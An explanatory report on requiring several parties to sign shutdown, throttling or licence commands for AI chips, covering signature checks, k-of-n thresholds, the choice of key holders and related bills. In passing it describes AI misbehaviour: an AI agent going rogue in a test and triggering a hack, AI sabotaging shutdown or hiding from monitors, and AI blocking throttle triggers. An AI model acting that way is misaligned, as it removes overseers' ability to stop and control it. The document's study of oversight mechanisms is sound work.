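# Requiring several parties to authorize the shutdown or throttling of AI chips

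## What chip shutdown commands are and why several parties might have to sign them

A chip shutdown command is a digitally signed message that makes an AI chip stop computing or slow down. Some proposals for governing AI would build a receiver for these messages into the chips that train and run large models, so that a regulator or treaty body could halt a dangerous project remotely, without the owner's cooperation. But whoever holds the signing key could also shut down or slow an industry and everything that runs on its chips. Multiparty authorization is a proposed remedy in which the chip obeys only when a set number of independent parties (states, institutions or companies) have signed the same command.

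Chips attract this sort of proposal because they are hard to hide and hard to copy. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that anyone can copy data, algorithms and trained models, but training a leading model often takes thousands of specialized chips in a large data centre that uses a great deal of power. A small number of firms also dominate key steps in making those chips. A government can therefore find the chips, count them and withhold them. A shutdown command would extend that control to chips that buyers already have.

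### How a chip can check a command

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic of neural networks, mostly multiplying large grids of numbers. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units, or GPUs. Firmware is the low-level software on the device itself. It starts the chip, sets its clock speed and power draw, and controls what other programs can access. An owner can run almost any program on an accelerator, but modern data-centre chips generally load only firmware that carries the manufacturer's digital signature. A shutdown scheme would have these chips also check signatures on shutdown commands, which would come from new signers.

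A digital signature depends on two linked numbers, a private key that the signer keeps secret and a public key that the signer publishes. The signer feeds the message and the private key into a formula and gets a third number, the signature. Anyone with the public key can then check whether the signature fits the message. Nobody can feasibly produce a signature that passes this check without the private key, and a signature on one message fails the check for any other.

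A small example using RSA, one of the oldest signature schemes, shows how signing and checking work. In this example, the public key is the pair (33, 3) and the private key is 7. To sign the message 4, the signer raises it to the 7th power, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. To check it, the chip raises 16 to the 3rd power, which gives 4,096, and divides by 33. The remainder is 4, which matches the message, so the signature is valid. Anybody could work out this private key, because 33 is easy to factor into 3 × 11. Real RSA keys use numbers of 600 digits or more, which are too long for any publicly known machine to factor. In real use, the signer also signs a short digest of the message instead of the message itself.

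To act on such a check, a chip needs the public key in memory that its owner cannot rewrite, and a circuit or small processor to run the check. It also needs a gate that uses the result to control something the chip needs in order to compute, such as its clock or its path to memory. The gate can enforce either a stop order or a licence. A stop order is a command for a running chip to halt or slow down. A licence is a signed permission to run at full speed for a limited time or amount of use. If it lapses and no valid new one has arrived, the chip stops or slows down. The term "governance command" covers stop orders, licences and signed messages that change a chip's rules.

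Requiring several signatures works only if the gate that enforces the requirement is secure, because an owner who can physically bypass it with lab equipment doesn't need the signatures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 proposed mechanisms, argues for a modest standard of security, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency's verification work, in which hardware must reveal tampering rather than be impossible to break.

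### The threshold and the two harms it has to balance

If a single key can sign shutdown commands, one theft, bribe or change of government is enough to let the wrong people issue them. A k-of-n threshold spreads this risk across n key holders, and the chip carries out a command only if at least k of them have signed it. Under a 3-of-5 rule, for example, a command needs signatures from any three of the five key holders.

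The rule has to guard against both wrongful and blocked shutdowns. A shutdown is wrongful if the agreed grounds for stopping the chips haven't been met. For example, a government might switch off a rival's data centres during a trade dispute, or a thief might do it with stolen keys. A shutdown is blocked when those grounds have been met but the chips keep running because too few key holders are willing to sign, able to sign, or reachable.

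If a stop order needs signatures from k of n holders, any k holders acting together can cause a wrongful shutdown, and any n − k + 1 holders who refuse or go missing can block a needed one. These two numbers always add up to n + 1, so with a fixed group of holders, more protection against one harm means less against the other. With five holders, a 1-of-5 rule lets a single rogue holder stop the chips, but a needed stop order fails only if all five fail to sign. A 5-of-5 rule means a wrongful shutdown takes all five holders, but one absentee can keep a dangerous system running. A 3-of-5 rule puts both numbers at three. Adding holders raises the total only if the new ones are really independent of the old ones.

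Both definitions depend on "agreed grounds", which no signature scheme can supply because the chip only counts signatures. If the holders never wrote down what justifies a stop order, two of them can disagree about whether the same event was a wrongful shutdown or a blocked one.

### From a split start switch to chip designs

The idea of dividing this power goes back at least to Sastry and colleagues' 2024 paper, which lists "hardware-based remote enforcement" and "preventing risky training runs via multiparty control" as separate ways to enforce rules through compute. Remote enforcement would let an authority act on a chip it does not possess, while multiparty control concerns who gets to decide. Sastry and colleagues proposed splitting the "start switch" for a risky training run, so that the run could begin only with several parties' consent. They called this speculative, and they differed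 widely among themselves over which of the paper's mechanisms, if any, were desirable. They also listed the centralization and concentration of power among the risks of compute governance, and a split switch is meant to reduce that risk.

A wrongful stop order can do more harm than a wrongful refusal to let a training run start. If the holders wrongly withhold consent to a training run, one developer waits, and expensive equipment stands idle or does other work. A wrongful stop order can hit chips that are already serving customers, perhaps including hospitals or power companies that rely on the service. Holders can also take a month to approve a planned training run without making anyone less safe, but if they argue for a month over a stop order, the damage may continue in the meantime. The 2024 proposal therefore applies only partly to shutdown. The cryptography is much the same, but errors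 do more harm and the holders have less time to decide.

Later work concentrated on the hardware. Ansari describes one design that spreads thousands of small licence-checking security blocks across the chip, and another that puts a "guarantee processor" beside it. This security processor sits in a tamper-resistant enclosure and monitors the instructions and data passing to and from the AI chip, so it could enforce rules on which computations the chip may perform. Nobody has published how much sending all of a chip's traffic through such a checkpoint would slow the chip. Ansari also cites a policy proposal by Ramiah and colleagues for a "Global Compute Pause Button", which would combine caps on computation with offline licensing and chip registries.

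### Authority in one office

Governments have so far favored a simpler arrangement, in which one official decides and a company complies. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would make that arrangement law. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on July 23, 2026. Days earlier, OpenAI had said that its AI agent went rogue during a security test and triggered a hack of the AI startup Hugging Face, as Rozen reported in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* (2026).

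The text that Lieu's office posted gives the power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. If the Secretary determines that a "covered incident" has occurred, the Secretary may order the company to stop running the model, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or shut the system down. Covered incidents come in four kinds:

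- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage;
- sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction;
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for instance by gaining unauthorized access to its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

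Review comes after the order is issued. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. The Secretary then has five days to answer, and if the Secretary doesn't answer, the request counts as refused. The company can also petition the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., within 60 days of the order. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

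In threshold terms, the bill's arrangement is 1-of-1, because only the Secretary's approval is required. The Secretary must consult the other two officials, but they can't veto an order, and a mistaken one could stand for a week before the Secretary has to report it to Congress. In exchange, the bill allows quick action and makes one person clearly responsible for each order, a serious advantage that a group of five key holders would have trouble matching.

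A shutdown can also be blocked when only one person has to approve it, because the legal grounds can be too narrow. The bill's emergency power begins only once an incident "has occurred", and incidents inside structured testing do not count. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach, which preceded the bill, began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The Secretary might therefore lack the power to act if a similar breach happened again. In late November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in January.

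The executive branch has already stopped AI models without such a statute. In June 2026 the Commerce Department placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two new models from Anthropic. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), Anthropic said the government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The controls barred only foreign nationals from using the models, but Anthropic "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month and Anthropic brought the models back.

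The stop went much further than the order required. A second or third signatory might have asked beforehand how Anthropic was supposed to tell foreigners from Americans, though that is a guess. Extra signatures don't by themselves make an imprecise tool more precise.

Both the bill and the June order apply to companies and models, not chips, so a company that shuts down a model can run another on the same processors a minute later. They also depend on the government being able to fine or prosecute the company, so they are of little use against a developer abroad or one that has decided to ignore the law. A signed command to the chip would not need the developer's consent. It would also be less selective, since halting a chip stops everything running on it, including unrelated software such as payroll.

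### What exists now

The Chip Security Act, which is about smuggling, is the closest thing to chip-level control before the US Congress. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a self-described legal amateur, quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of enactment, that version would require exported advanced chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that lets the Commerce Department verify whether someone has illegally diverted them. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or something physical. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the options are facility inspections, company attestations, and location signals from the chip.

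The requirement that Rehman quotes is to find out where a chip is. It does not cover shutting chips down on command or having several parties sign the command. Commerce could later require "enhanced" mechanisms, but on the committee's timetable that might take until four years after enactment. If the department chose location signals, chips would probably need a protected way to prove their identity to an outside party. A shutdown scheme could build on that feature, but chips would not gain it if the department chose inspections instead.

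The bill is close to passage. On December 3, 2026, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it and two other chip measures to the annual defence bill. His was the last approval needed, as Faisal reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), and the final text was due within days. Nvidia has said it will require some foreign customers who rent out computing power to adopt software that can track processors for US government audits.

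Even location checks, a much smaller request than a chip that halts on an outsider's orders, have been contentious. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the act's mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's people told him privately that they could do it, though Newsroom America notes that they never put this in writing.

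Multiparty control is even further off. Ansari grades each mechanism as currently deployable, near-term, requiring research and development, or speculative, which means a concept without a clear path to implementation. On-chip metering, in which the chip counts its own computations, gets the third grade. Ansari cites an estimate from Aarne and colleagues that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop it, and that it would then take another four years before enough of the world's chips had it. Multiparty control of training runs is graded speculative. As of April 2026, Ansari found no prototype and no detailed design for distributing the authority to disable chips among several parties. Evidence on how such a scheme would behave therefore has to come from the design papers and from other systems that require several people to act together, such as the locks on nuclear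 weapons.

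## Deciding whether signatures stop a chip or keep it running

Before anyone picks the key holders, the designer has to decide what a chip does when no message arrives. It can keep running until the holders sign a stop order, or it can halt unless they keep signing licences.

This choice comes first because it changes what a k-of-n threshold means. Suppose there are five holders and all of them must sign. If they sign stop orders, the chips shut down only when all five agree. If they sign the licences that keep the chips running, any one of them can shut the chips down by not signing. Two treaties could therefore both require "unanimous approval", with one letting a single state block a shutdown and the other letting it cause one.

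### Why designers prefer licences

A stop order works only if it reaches the chip. An owner who expects one can keep the chips running by unplugging the network cable or moving the machines into a metal-lined room that blocks radio signals. If the chips were smuggled, the parties authorizing the order may not even know where to send it. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, argues that chips should halt by default because nobody can count on an "off" signal reaching hardware that is hidden, shielded and offline. Petrie calls this a deadman's switch, after the pedal that a train driver must keep pressing to stop the brakes from coming on. Isolating such a chip does not help the owner keep it running, because it also blocks the next licence.

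*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had already proposed "operating licenses" for AI chips. A security module would block the chip unless the manufacturer or a regulator kept renewing a digital key. Some commercial hardware works in a similar way. In their pause-button proposal, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Ramiah and colleagues cite Intel On Demand, which unlocks features of Intel's Xeon server processors through firmware. But a developer with a forbidden project has much more reason to attack such a lock than an Intel customer does. CNAS accepts that commercial versions of these features generally aren't built to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip.

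Licences also suit air-gapped data centres, which deliberately have no outside network connection, because someone can carry a licence in on a storage device. If the authority stops issuing licences, chips stop working once their existing ones run out, wherever the chips are. Ramiah and colleagues therefore treat refusal to renew as a way to pause hardware that buyers already own.

### How a security block checks a licence

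Petrie's 2025 design scatters thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across an AI chip. Each block controls a piece of logic that the chip can't do without, such as a switch that sends packets of data left or right. The blocks work independently, and each goes through the same cycle:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero and its piece of logic doesn't work. The block generates a nonce, a random 128-bit number that serves for one request only.
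2. The chip collects the nonces from all its blocks, and the owner sends them to whoever authorizes use, here the key holders.
3. If the holders approve, they sign the nonces. Each signed nonce is a licence for one block.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key hardwired into its circuit. It also checks that the licence matches the nonce it generated.
5. If the licence passes, the block adds a set amount to its allowance. It then subtracts one for each operation it lets through.
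6. When the allowance reaches zero, the block halts its piece of logic until another valid licence arrives.

The nonce stops an owner from reusing an old licence. If a million chips each had 10,000 blocks, and every block renewed its licence twice a day for five years, they would use about 36 trillion nonces. The chance that a new nonce matched any of those would be about one in ten trillion trillion.

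An attacker who cuts the chip open and reads every wire finds only the public key, which doesn't help in forging a licence. Because that key is hardwired, nobody can replace it after manufacture, even for legitimate reasons.

The signature check takes up most of a block's area. A compact circuit for it needs about 9,000 logic gates, or about 36,000 transistors at four per gate. Petrie allows 40,000 transistors for the whole block. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 billion, so one block would add one transistor for every two million already there. Ten thousand blocks would add 400 million transistors, about 0.5% of the chip's total.

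The thousands of blocks are meant to make an attack laborious. A lab with a focused ion beam, which can cut and rewire circuits, might bypass one block. To use the chip, it would have to defeat most of the others without damaging the logic beside them, then repeat the work on the next chip. Petrie aims to prevent unauthorized use of 10,000 or more chips at a time, a more modest goal than making every chip unbreakable. Ansari sees a weakness in the layout because the blocks are exposed across the chip's surface, with no single tamper-proof boundary around them, and rates off-switches of this type as still needing research and development.

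The cycle works the same way however many parties sign. Petrie suggests requiring several independent parties to cooperate to use the signing keys, mainly because a thief with a single all-powerful key could license any number of chips. Requiring several parties would need more thought in one of the backup designs. To guard against quantum computers, Petrie would have some blocks check a secret shared with the authorizer instead of a public-key signature, and anybody who holds such a secret can issue licences alone.

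### What licences cost honest owners

With licences, a broken network connection eventually halts a chip that nobody wants to stop, which would not happen with stop orders. Petrie would therefore make each licence last for days, to give owners time to restore the connection, and would plan for satellite links or couriers carrying storage devices.

The chip's allowance starts at zero whenever it powers on, so a power cut also erases any remaining time, and the chip does no work until new licences arrive. A storm that took out both the electricity and the network could leave a data centre's processors idle even after the power returned.

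The scheme also sends data out of the data centre. Petrie estimates that the nonces come to about 10 kilobytes. That is tiny, but an air-gapped data centre is meant to let nothing out, and 10 kilobytes is more than enough to hide a password. The estimate fits a chip with somewhat under a thousand blocks. A chip with ten thousand blocks and 16-byte nonces would send 160 kilobytes.

A flaw in the blocks could also disable a chip even if its owner has every permission. Petrie expects chip firms to manage this with the testing they already apply to other circuits, which seems reasonable because any modern chip contains many parts whose failure would ruin it. It would be far worse if every copy of the signing keys were destroyed, because all the chips would stop permanently.

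Longer licences ease the network problem, but they also let chips run on for longer after the holders have decided to stop them.

### Firmware licences, slow chips and graded limits

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides a licensing scheme into the licence, a meter that tracks use, and a mechanism that throttles the chip when the licence runs out. Designers have proposed quite different versions of each.

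Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, puts all of this into firmware so that it could run on chips already sold. The licence is a small file, signed by the regulator, that contains a number of clock cycles (the ticks that pace a processor), the chip's ID and a licence number. Petrie's example licence allows a million billion cycles, which would last a little over eight days on a chip running at 1.41 billion cycles a second, the speed of Nvidia's older A100.

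When the chip starts up, or when its allowance runs out, the firmware looks for a licence with the right chip ID, a reasonable allowance, a valid signature and a number higher than any it has accepted before. It records that number so the owner can't use the licence again, then lets the chip run until the meter reaches zero. As with the security blocks, switching the chip off loses any remaining allowance.

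The basic firmware version has no nonce, so a regulator can write licences in advance. That suits air-gapped sites, whose owners could email a list of chip IDs. But owners could also stockpile licences. An owner with 50 unused eight-day licences could keep a chip running for more than a year after the regulator stopped issuing them. Petrie proposes making chips prove they have used their old licences before the regulator sends more.

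Memory is another constraint, because the record of used licences has to be stored where the owner can't rewrite it. The natural place is a set of one-time fuses on the chip, but perhaps only tens or hundreds are free. If each licence used one fuse, a chip with 100 free fuses and a five-year working life would need licences that lasted 18 days on average.

Firmware licensing is attractive because it could be deployed quickly. In April 2024 Petrie thought engineers could produce a proof of concept in three months and a sturdier version in six, with deployment within a year. But Ramiah and colleagues rate firmware licensing low on tamper resistance, and an attacker has to defeat only one mechanism instead of thousands. Petrie presents the firmware version as a stopgap that could use the same licences and approval process as later, stronger hardware.

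A chip can slow down instead of shutting off when its licence lapses. Ansari describes a scheme called Offline Licensing, from the research institute RAND, in which a GPU without a valid licence drops to 1% of its performance. A job that took a day would then take more than three months, which would effectively halt a large training run. An honest owner whose renewal is late would be slightly better off than with a full shutdown, since the machine might still respond to basic commands or finish saving its work.

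The most detailed work on slowing chips down came out in July 2026. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, looked for ways to slow a language model while leaving other programs on the same chip mostly alone. They simulated an A100 and tested limits on its memory system, which feeds data to the arithmetic units. Four limits did well:

- shrinking the L2 cache, a store of recently used data on the chip;
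- adding a delay to every request that goes to that cache;
- capping how often the cache can reply;
- restricting access to the smaller shared memory inside each processor core.

The effect depended on what the model was doing. A language model first reads the whole prompt, then writes its answer one small piece at a time. Cutting the cache to an eighth of its size slowed the reading by 80% and the writing by only 3%. Making the cache's delay eight times longer slowed the writing by 80% and the reading by 3%. An authority that wanted to slow both would have to apply both limits.

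Each mechanism needs at most about 10,000 extra flip-flops (circuits that store a single bit), a negligible number on a GPU. In tests on the reading phase, the chip settled at its new speed within 5,000 to 80,000 clock cycles, or less than 60 microseconds on an A100. Ma and Forzani also ran six programs unrelated to language models, from scientific computing, format conversion and graphics. The memory limits slowed these programs much less than they slowed language models, except for one simulation program that also uses shared memory heavily. Switching off processor cores slowed nearly every program.

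A selective limit would make a wrongful shutdown less destructive, which bears on the objection that halting a chip also halts the payroll software running on it. It would also be a weaker response to a real danger, since a model slowed by 80% still runs at a fifth of its speed, and an owner with five times as many chips could make up the loss. These results come from simulations of one older chip and cover only models answering prompts, so they don't show how much the same limits would slow a training run.

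Ma and Forzani leave open who should trigger the limits, but they require the chip to verify any outside trigger cryptographically. They note that an AI model or a person might try to intercept or block the trigger, which is the same problem a stop order has. If the limits came on when a licence lapsed, blocking messages would not prevent them.

### Counting who can cause each harm

Under a k-of-n threshold, the smallest group that can always prevent a valid command has n − k + 1 members. If they all refuse to sign, only k − 1 parties are left, one too few. If only n − k refuse, the remaining k can still sign.

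With stop orders, what that group prevents is a shutdown, which gives the trade-off already described. With licences, the group prevents the chips from running, so the two numbers swap places. Any n − k + 1 holders can shut the chips down wrongfully by withholding signatures, and any k can block a needed shutdown by continuing to sign. Here are both systems side by side for five holders:

| Signatures required | Stop orders: wrongful shutdown | Stop orders: blocked shutdown | Licences: wrongful shutdown | Licences: blocked shutdown |
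|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | any 1 signs | all 5 refuse | all 5 withhold | any 1 keeps signing |
| 3 of 5 | any 3 sign | any 3 refuse | any 3 withhold | any 3 keep signing |
| 4 of 5 | any 4 sign | any 2 refuse | any 2 withhold | any 4 keep signing |
| 5 of 5 | all 5 sign | any 1 refuses | any 1 withholds | all 5 keep signing |

Every licence rule divides power in the same way as some stop-order rule. Under either a 4-of-5 licence or a 2-of-5 stop order, for instance, any two holders can shut the chips down, and it takes four to keep them running.

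Under both stop orders and licences, a holder who is ill, offline or locked out of the key store counts as refusing to sign. If too many holders are absent, a chip that needs a signed stop order to shut down keeps running even if it is dangerous, while a chip that needs a signed licence to run stops even if it is harmless.

Licences also give holders many more chances to fail, because enough of them have to sign at every renewal. If each of five holders independently has a 5% chance of failing to sign in time, three or more will fail together about once in 860 attempts. That is a small risk for a 3-of-5 stop order needed once in ten years. But a 3-of-5 licence renewed weekly requires 52 successful attempts a year, so the chance of at least one accidental halt is about 6% a year. For a 4-of-5 licence, it is about 70%. The 5% figure is invented, and holders who signed early would do much better,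 but any licensing scheme has to deal with the way risk accumulates over repeated renewals.

A designer could build chips that need licences and also obey stop orders. Connected chips would stop at once, and hidden ones would stop when their licences ran out. This helps with delivery, but the counting rule still applies. With a 4-of-5 rule for both kinds of command, two holders can cause a wrongful shutdown by refusing to sign licences, and four can block a needed one by signing licences and refusing to sign the stop order. The two numbers still add up to six, which is n + 1.

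### A licence from any one state

In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) discuss the flexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee), a design that puts a guarantee processor beside the AI chip. For international use, they suggest that a signed licence from any one of a set of major states could be enough to keep a chip running.

For licences, the 1-of-5 row gives the strongest protection against wrongful shutdown, because a chip would stop only if all five states withheld their signatures. Each state could always license its own chips, even if the other four objected. Some governments might accept no other rule, since it answers an objection that Ansari considers more serious than any technical one, that many states will refuse to give anyone else the power to disable their hardware.

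The drawback, shown in the same row, is that any one state can block a shutdown. This may not matter much against a criminal group with stolen chips, since no government is likely to want to help it. It matters a great deal if the dangerous project belongs to one of the five states, or to a company that one of them protects. That state keeps the chips running by continuing to sign, even if the other four agree that the grounds for stopping them exist.

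The any-one-state rule also undermines another use that Aarne and Petrie see for licences. They worry that a government could send some of its chips to a secret data centre and claim to have lost them. If other states could see that nobody was licensing those chips, they would have some reason to believe the claim. But under this rule the government that hid the chips can license them itself and has no reason to tell anyone.

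Theft also gets easier, because a thief who steals any one of the five keys can issue unlimited licences, and admitting a sixth state adds a sixth key to steal. In the 2024 firmware paper, Petrie suggests that each licence might need signatures from two-thirds of the approved regulators, to limit the damage from a leaked key. With five regulators, a thief would then need four keys, but any two regulators could halt every chip by withholding their signatures. Petrie has therefore suggested licence rules from two different rows of the table, one to guard against stolen keys and the other against states that abuse their power. With five holders, no single row is best against both risks.

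The rule at the other end of the table requires every holder to sign every licence. Aarne and Petrie discuss a version of this too, in which each bloc of states could disable much of the others' AI computing power, as one way to stop any state from getting too far ahead in AI. They don't expect anyone to use this veto regularly. It would give states that had fallen behind some leverage to press the leaders to slow down or share their technology. A leading state might not agree to this arrangement.

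This veto does not prevent one party from controlling shutdown. Ansari describes a related proposal by Petrie and colleagues, in which operating licences would need approval from all, or a majority, of a defined set of governments, and suggests that such structures could reduce any single party's control over the kill switch. With five governments, a majority rule would do that, because three would have to withhold their signatures to stop a chip. If approval had to be unanimous, any one of them could stop it alone.

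## Choosing the key holders and how many must sign

A chip can count signatures but can't verify that they come from separate parties, which depends on who gets the keys. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a paper on how outsiders could govern deployed AI agents, argues that whoever holds the key for signing compute licences is the governance authority. It calls custody of that key "a first-class trust assumption, not an implementation detail". Most designers have left open who should hold the keys, and Ansari lists the choice of signatories among the major unanswered questions about multiparty control.

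### Who could hold a key

A good key holder is independent, so no other holder can make it sign or refuse. It can judge whether the agreed grounds for stopping the chips exist, and it has reasons of its own to reject an abusive order. The obvious candidates all fall short somewhere:

| Candidate | Independence | Competence | Reason to refuse an abusive stop order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival state | High, unless rivals strike a deal | Has intelligence agencies and AI experts | Strong if its own chips are at risk, weak if only a competitor's are |
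| Bloc of states | Depends on its largest member | Pooled but uneven | Protects its members |
| International body | Depends on who funds and appoints it | Would need to build it | Wants to look neutral |
| National executive | Can give orders to many domestic holders | Has intelligence and can act fast | Weak, since it may be the abuser |
| Court | High where judges have secure tenure | Strong on law, weak on engineering | Exists partly to check the executive |
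| Regulator | Depends on who can dismiss its head | Can hire technical staff | Has a legal mandate to follow |
| Chip maker | Subject to its home government | Knows the hardware, but not what owners run on it | Would lose customers |
| Data-centre operator | Subject to its host government | Knows which customers a stop would hit | Loses revenue from any stop, justified or not |

Rival states are the key holders that a single actor would find hardest to control at the same time. They can also check the evidence for themselves. Aarne and Petrie expect national intelligence agencies to look for violations of a chip agreement, much as they now do with nuclear weapons technology. But a rival state might still abuse its key. Although it has strong reasons to reject an order that would stop its own data centres, it might willingly sign one that stops a competitor's.

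An international body could avoid this problem if every major power trusted it. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, consider such a body extremely difficult to find or create, and propose the guarantee processor as a substitute. Someone still has to set the processor's rules, and the paper leaves open who, with options ranging from the chip's owner to a quorum of states. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes a simpler arrangement in which a central authority renews licences.

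Giving an international body a key may not add an independent holder. Suppose five states each hold one key, and three of them control the board of an agency that holds a sixth. Those three states effectively hold four keys, so under a 4-of-6 rule they could shut down chips without the other two states.

The companies know things that governments don't, such as whether a hospital depends on a particular data centre. But Ansari notes that cloud providers already routinely suspend accounts and withhold chips, so an operator doesn't need a key to stop its own machines. A key would mainly help it block a stop, and it has a financial reason to do that even when the stop is justified.

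A company may also be unable to resist the government where it operates, as when Anthropic suspended two models in June. Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that a state leaving an agreement might seize any resources on its territory. A state that seized a data centre could probably also take the operator's key or order the staff to sign, so an operator and its host state are a poor choice for two separate key holders.

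### Holders who answer to the same person

Dividing keys within one country raises the same problem. Suppose the United States gave one key each to a cabinet secretary, an independent regulator and a court, and required two of the three to sign. The secretary would then need to persuade either the regulator or the court.

That protection weakened on June 29, 2026, when the Supreme Court upheld President Trump's firing of Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that the court voted six to three and overturned a 91-year-old precedent. According to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026), presidents can now remove the heads of most independent regulatory agencies at will.

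A president who wanted to shut down chips could therefore tell the secretary to sign, dismiss a regulator who refused, and appoint one who would sign. One person would control enough keys to satisfy the 2-of-3 rule. The president could also block any stop order by telling the same two officials to refuse.

The same day's rulings left the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, better protected. Bomboy (2026) explains in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* that the court held, in a separate, narrow decision, that the administration had failed to let a Fed official argue her case before firing her for cause. Congress might try to model a chip regulator on the Fed, but it couldn't count on the court treating a new agency the same way.

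A reviewer should therefore group the holders by who can instruct or replace them. In a system of stop orders, nobody should control k holders, enough to cause a wrongful shutdown, or n − k + 1, enough to block a needed one. The American example fails both tests. If the rule required the court's signature plus either of the others, the president could no longer shut chips down alone, but could still block any order by having both officials refuse. To pass, the scheme would need another holder whom the president can't instruct or dismiss. The president's officials would then share one key, the court and the new holder would have one each, and any two of the three could authorize a shutdown. The scheme would still depend heavily on the court. Judges already approve search warrants after hearing only one side, but deciding whether an AI system is out of control is a less familiar task, and the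 same court might later have to hear a challenge to the order it signed.

### Unanimous approvers or a supermajority

Aarne and Petrie compare two ways for states to share authority over changes to the ruleset that a guarantee processor enforces. Much of their analysis also applies to stop orders, since a new ruleset could forbid nearly everything a chip does.

In the version they favor, a small group of "approvers" must all sign each change. The approvers would be major states or blocs, and the manufacturer would put their public keys into the guarantee processor when assembling the device. Since any approver can refuse, no group can use a rule change to attack another approver, and new restrictions require real agreement about the danger.

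If every party must sign, the one most willing to take risks decides how much risk everyone takes. Suppose five governments would sign an order to stop an AI project if they thought the chance of catastrophe was at least 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 60% respectively. If they all agree on the probability, an order that needs three signatures goes through once that probability reaches 10%, one that needs four at 20%, and one that needs all five at 60%. Requiring a sixth government to sign as well could raise that last figure but not lower it. Aarne and Petrie also expect a larger group to take longer to agree, which is awkward when the technology changes quickly.

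The alternative is to decide by majority or supermajority vote. States could have different numbers of votes, and Aarne and Petrie think some multinational companies might have enough leverage to negotiate votes of their own. No single government could then block a new restriction, but the others could combine to target one state, for instance by passing a ruleset that throttled a type of chip or model used mainly by that state. They might do this because of a political quarrel or to make the leading AI power share its technology.

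For this reason, Aarne and Petrie expect major states to demand enough votes to block a change on their own. They give the number as n − k, which is one vote too few. In a system with nine votes (n) where six must approve (k), n − k is three. A state with three votes has no veto, because the other six votes are enough to approve the change. The state needs four votes, or n − k + 1, so that only five are left.

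Giving several states a veto can turn a supermajority rule into unanimity among approvers. If three states each have three of the nine votes, each can block a change only if the threshold is at least seven, and at seven all three must agree. If a small fourth state then joins with one vote and the threshold rises to eight, its vote can never change the result. The three large states have nine votes between them and can pass anything they agree on, while any two of them plus the small state have only seven.

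Aarne and Petrie suggest giving smaller states a say by letting them act together as one approver. That would give the group a veto, but it would also add an approver that might have a high tolerance for risk.

Aarne and Petrie point out that a supermajority's power over a single state could help prevent a dangerous concentration of power. Some states might accept the risk of being outvoted if they were unsure which of them would end up on the losing side. A country that already leads in AI seems less likely to agree, because it can guess that the others would vote to restrict its chips.

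A "baseline ruleset", a permanent list of allowed computations that a chip could fall back on if its owner's government rejected the new rules, might make the loss easier to bear. But Aarne and Petrie think it would be very difficult technically in early versions of the hardware, and they doubt that a major state would accept being shut out of advanced AI research indefinitely.

### How independence affects the numbers

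To see how much protection each threshold gives, suppose there are five key holders, and chips shut down only when k of them sign a stop order. Each holder has a 10% chance of being captured, meaning an attacker gains control of its signature through theft, bribery or pressure. In a real emergency, each has a 90% chance of being reachable and signing. For now, assume that what happens to one holder doesn't affect the others.

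Under a 3-of-5 rule, the attacker needs at least three keys. There are ten ways to choose three holders from five, and the chance that an attacker captures exactly those three is 0.1³ × 0.9², or 0.00081. Multiplying by ten gives 0.0081. Adding the chances of capturing exactly four (0.00045) and all five (0.00001) gives 0.00856. The same method produces the first two columns of figures below:

| Signatures required | Attacker captures enough keys | Enough holders are reachable | Attacker captures enough keys, with a 2% shared failure |
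|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 0.410 | 0.99999 | 0.421 |
| 2 of 5 | 0.081 | 0.9995 | 0.100 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.00856 | 0.991 | 0.028 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.00046 | 0.919 | 0.0205 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00001 | 0.590 | 0.0200 |

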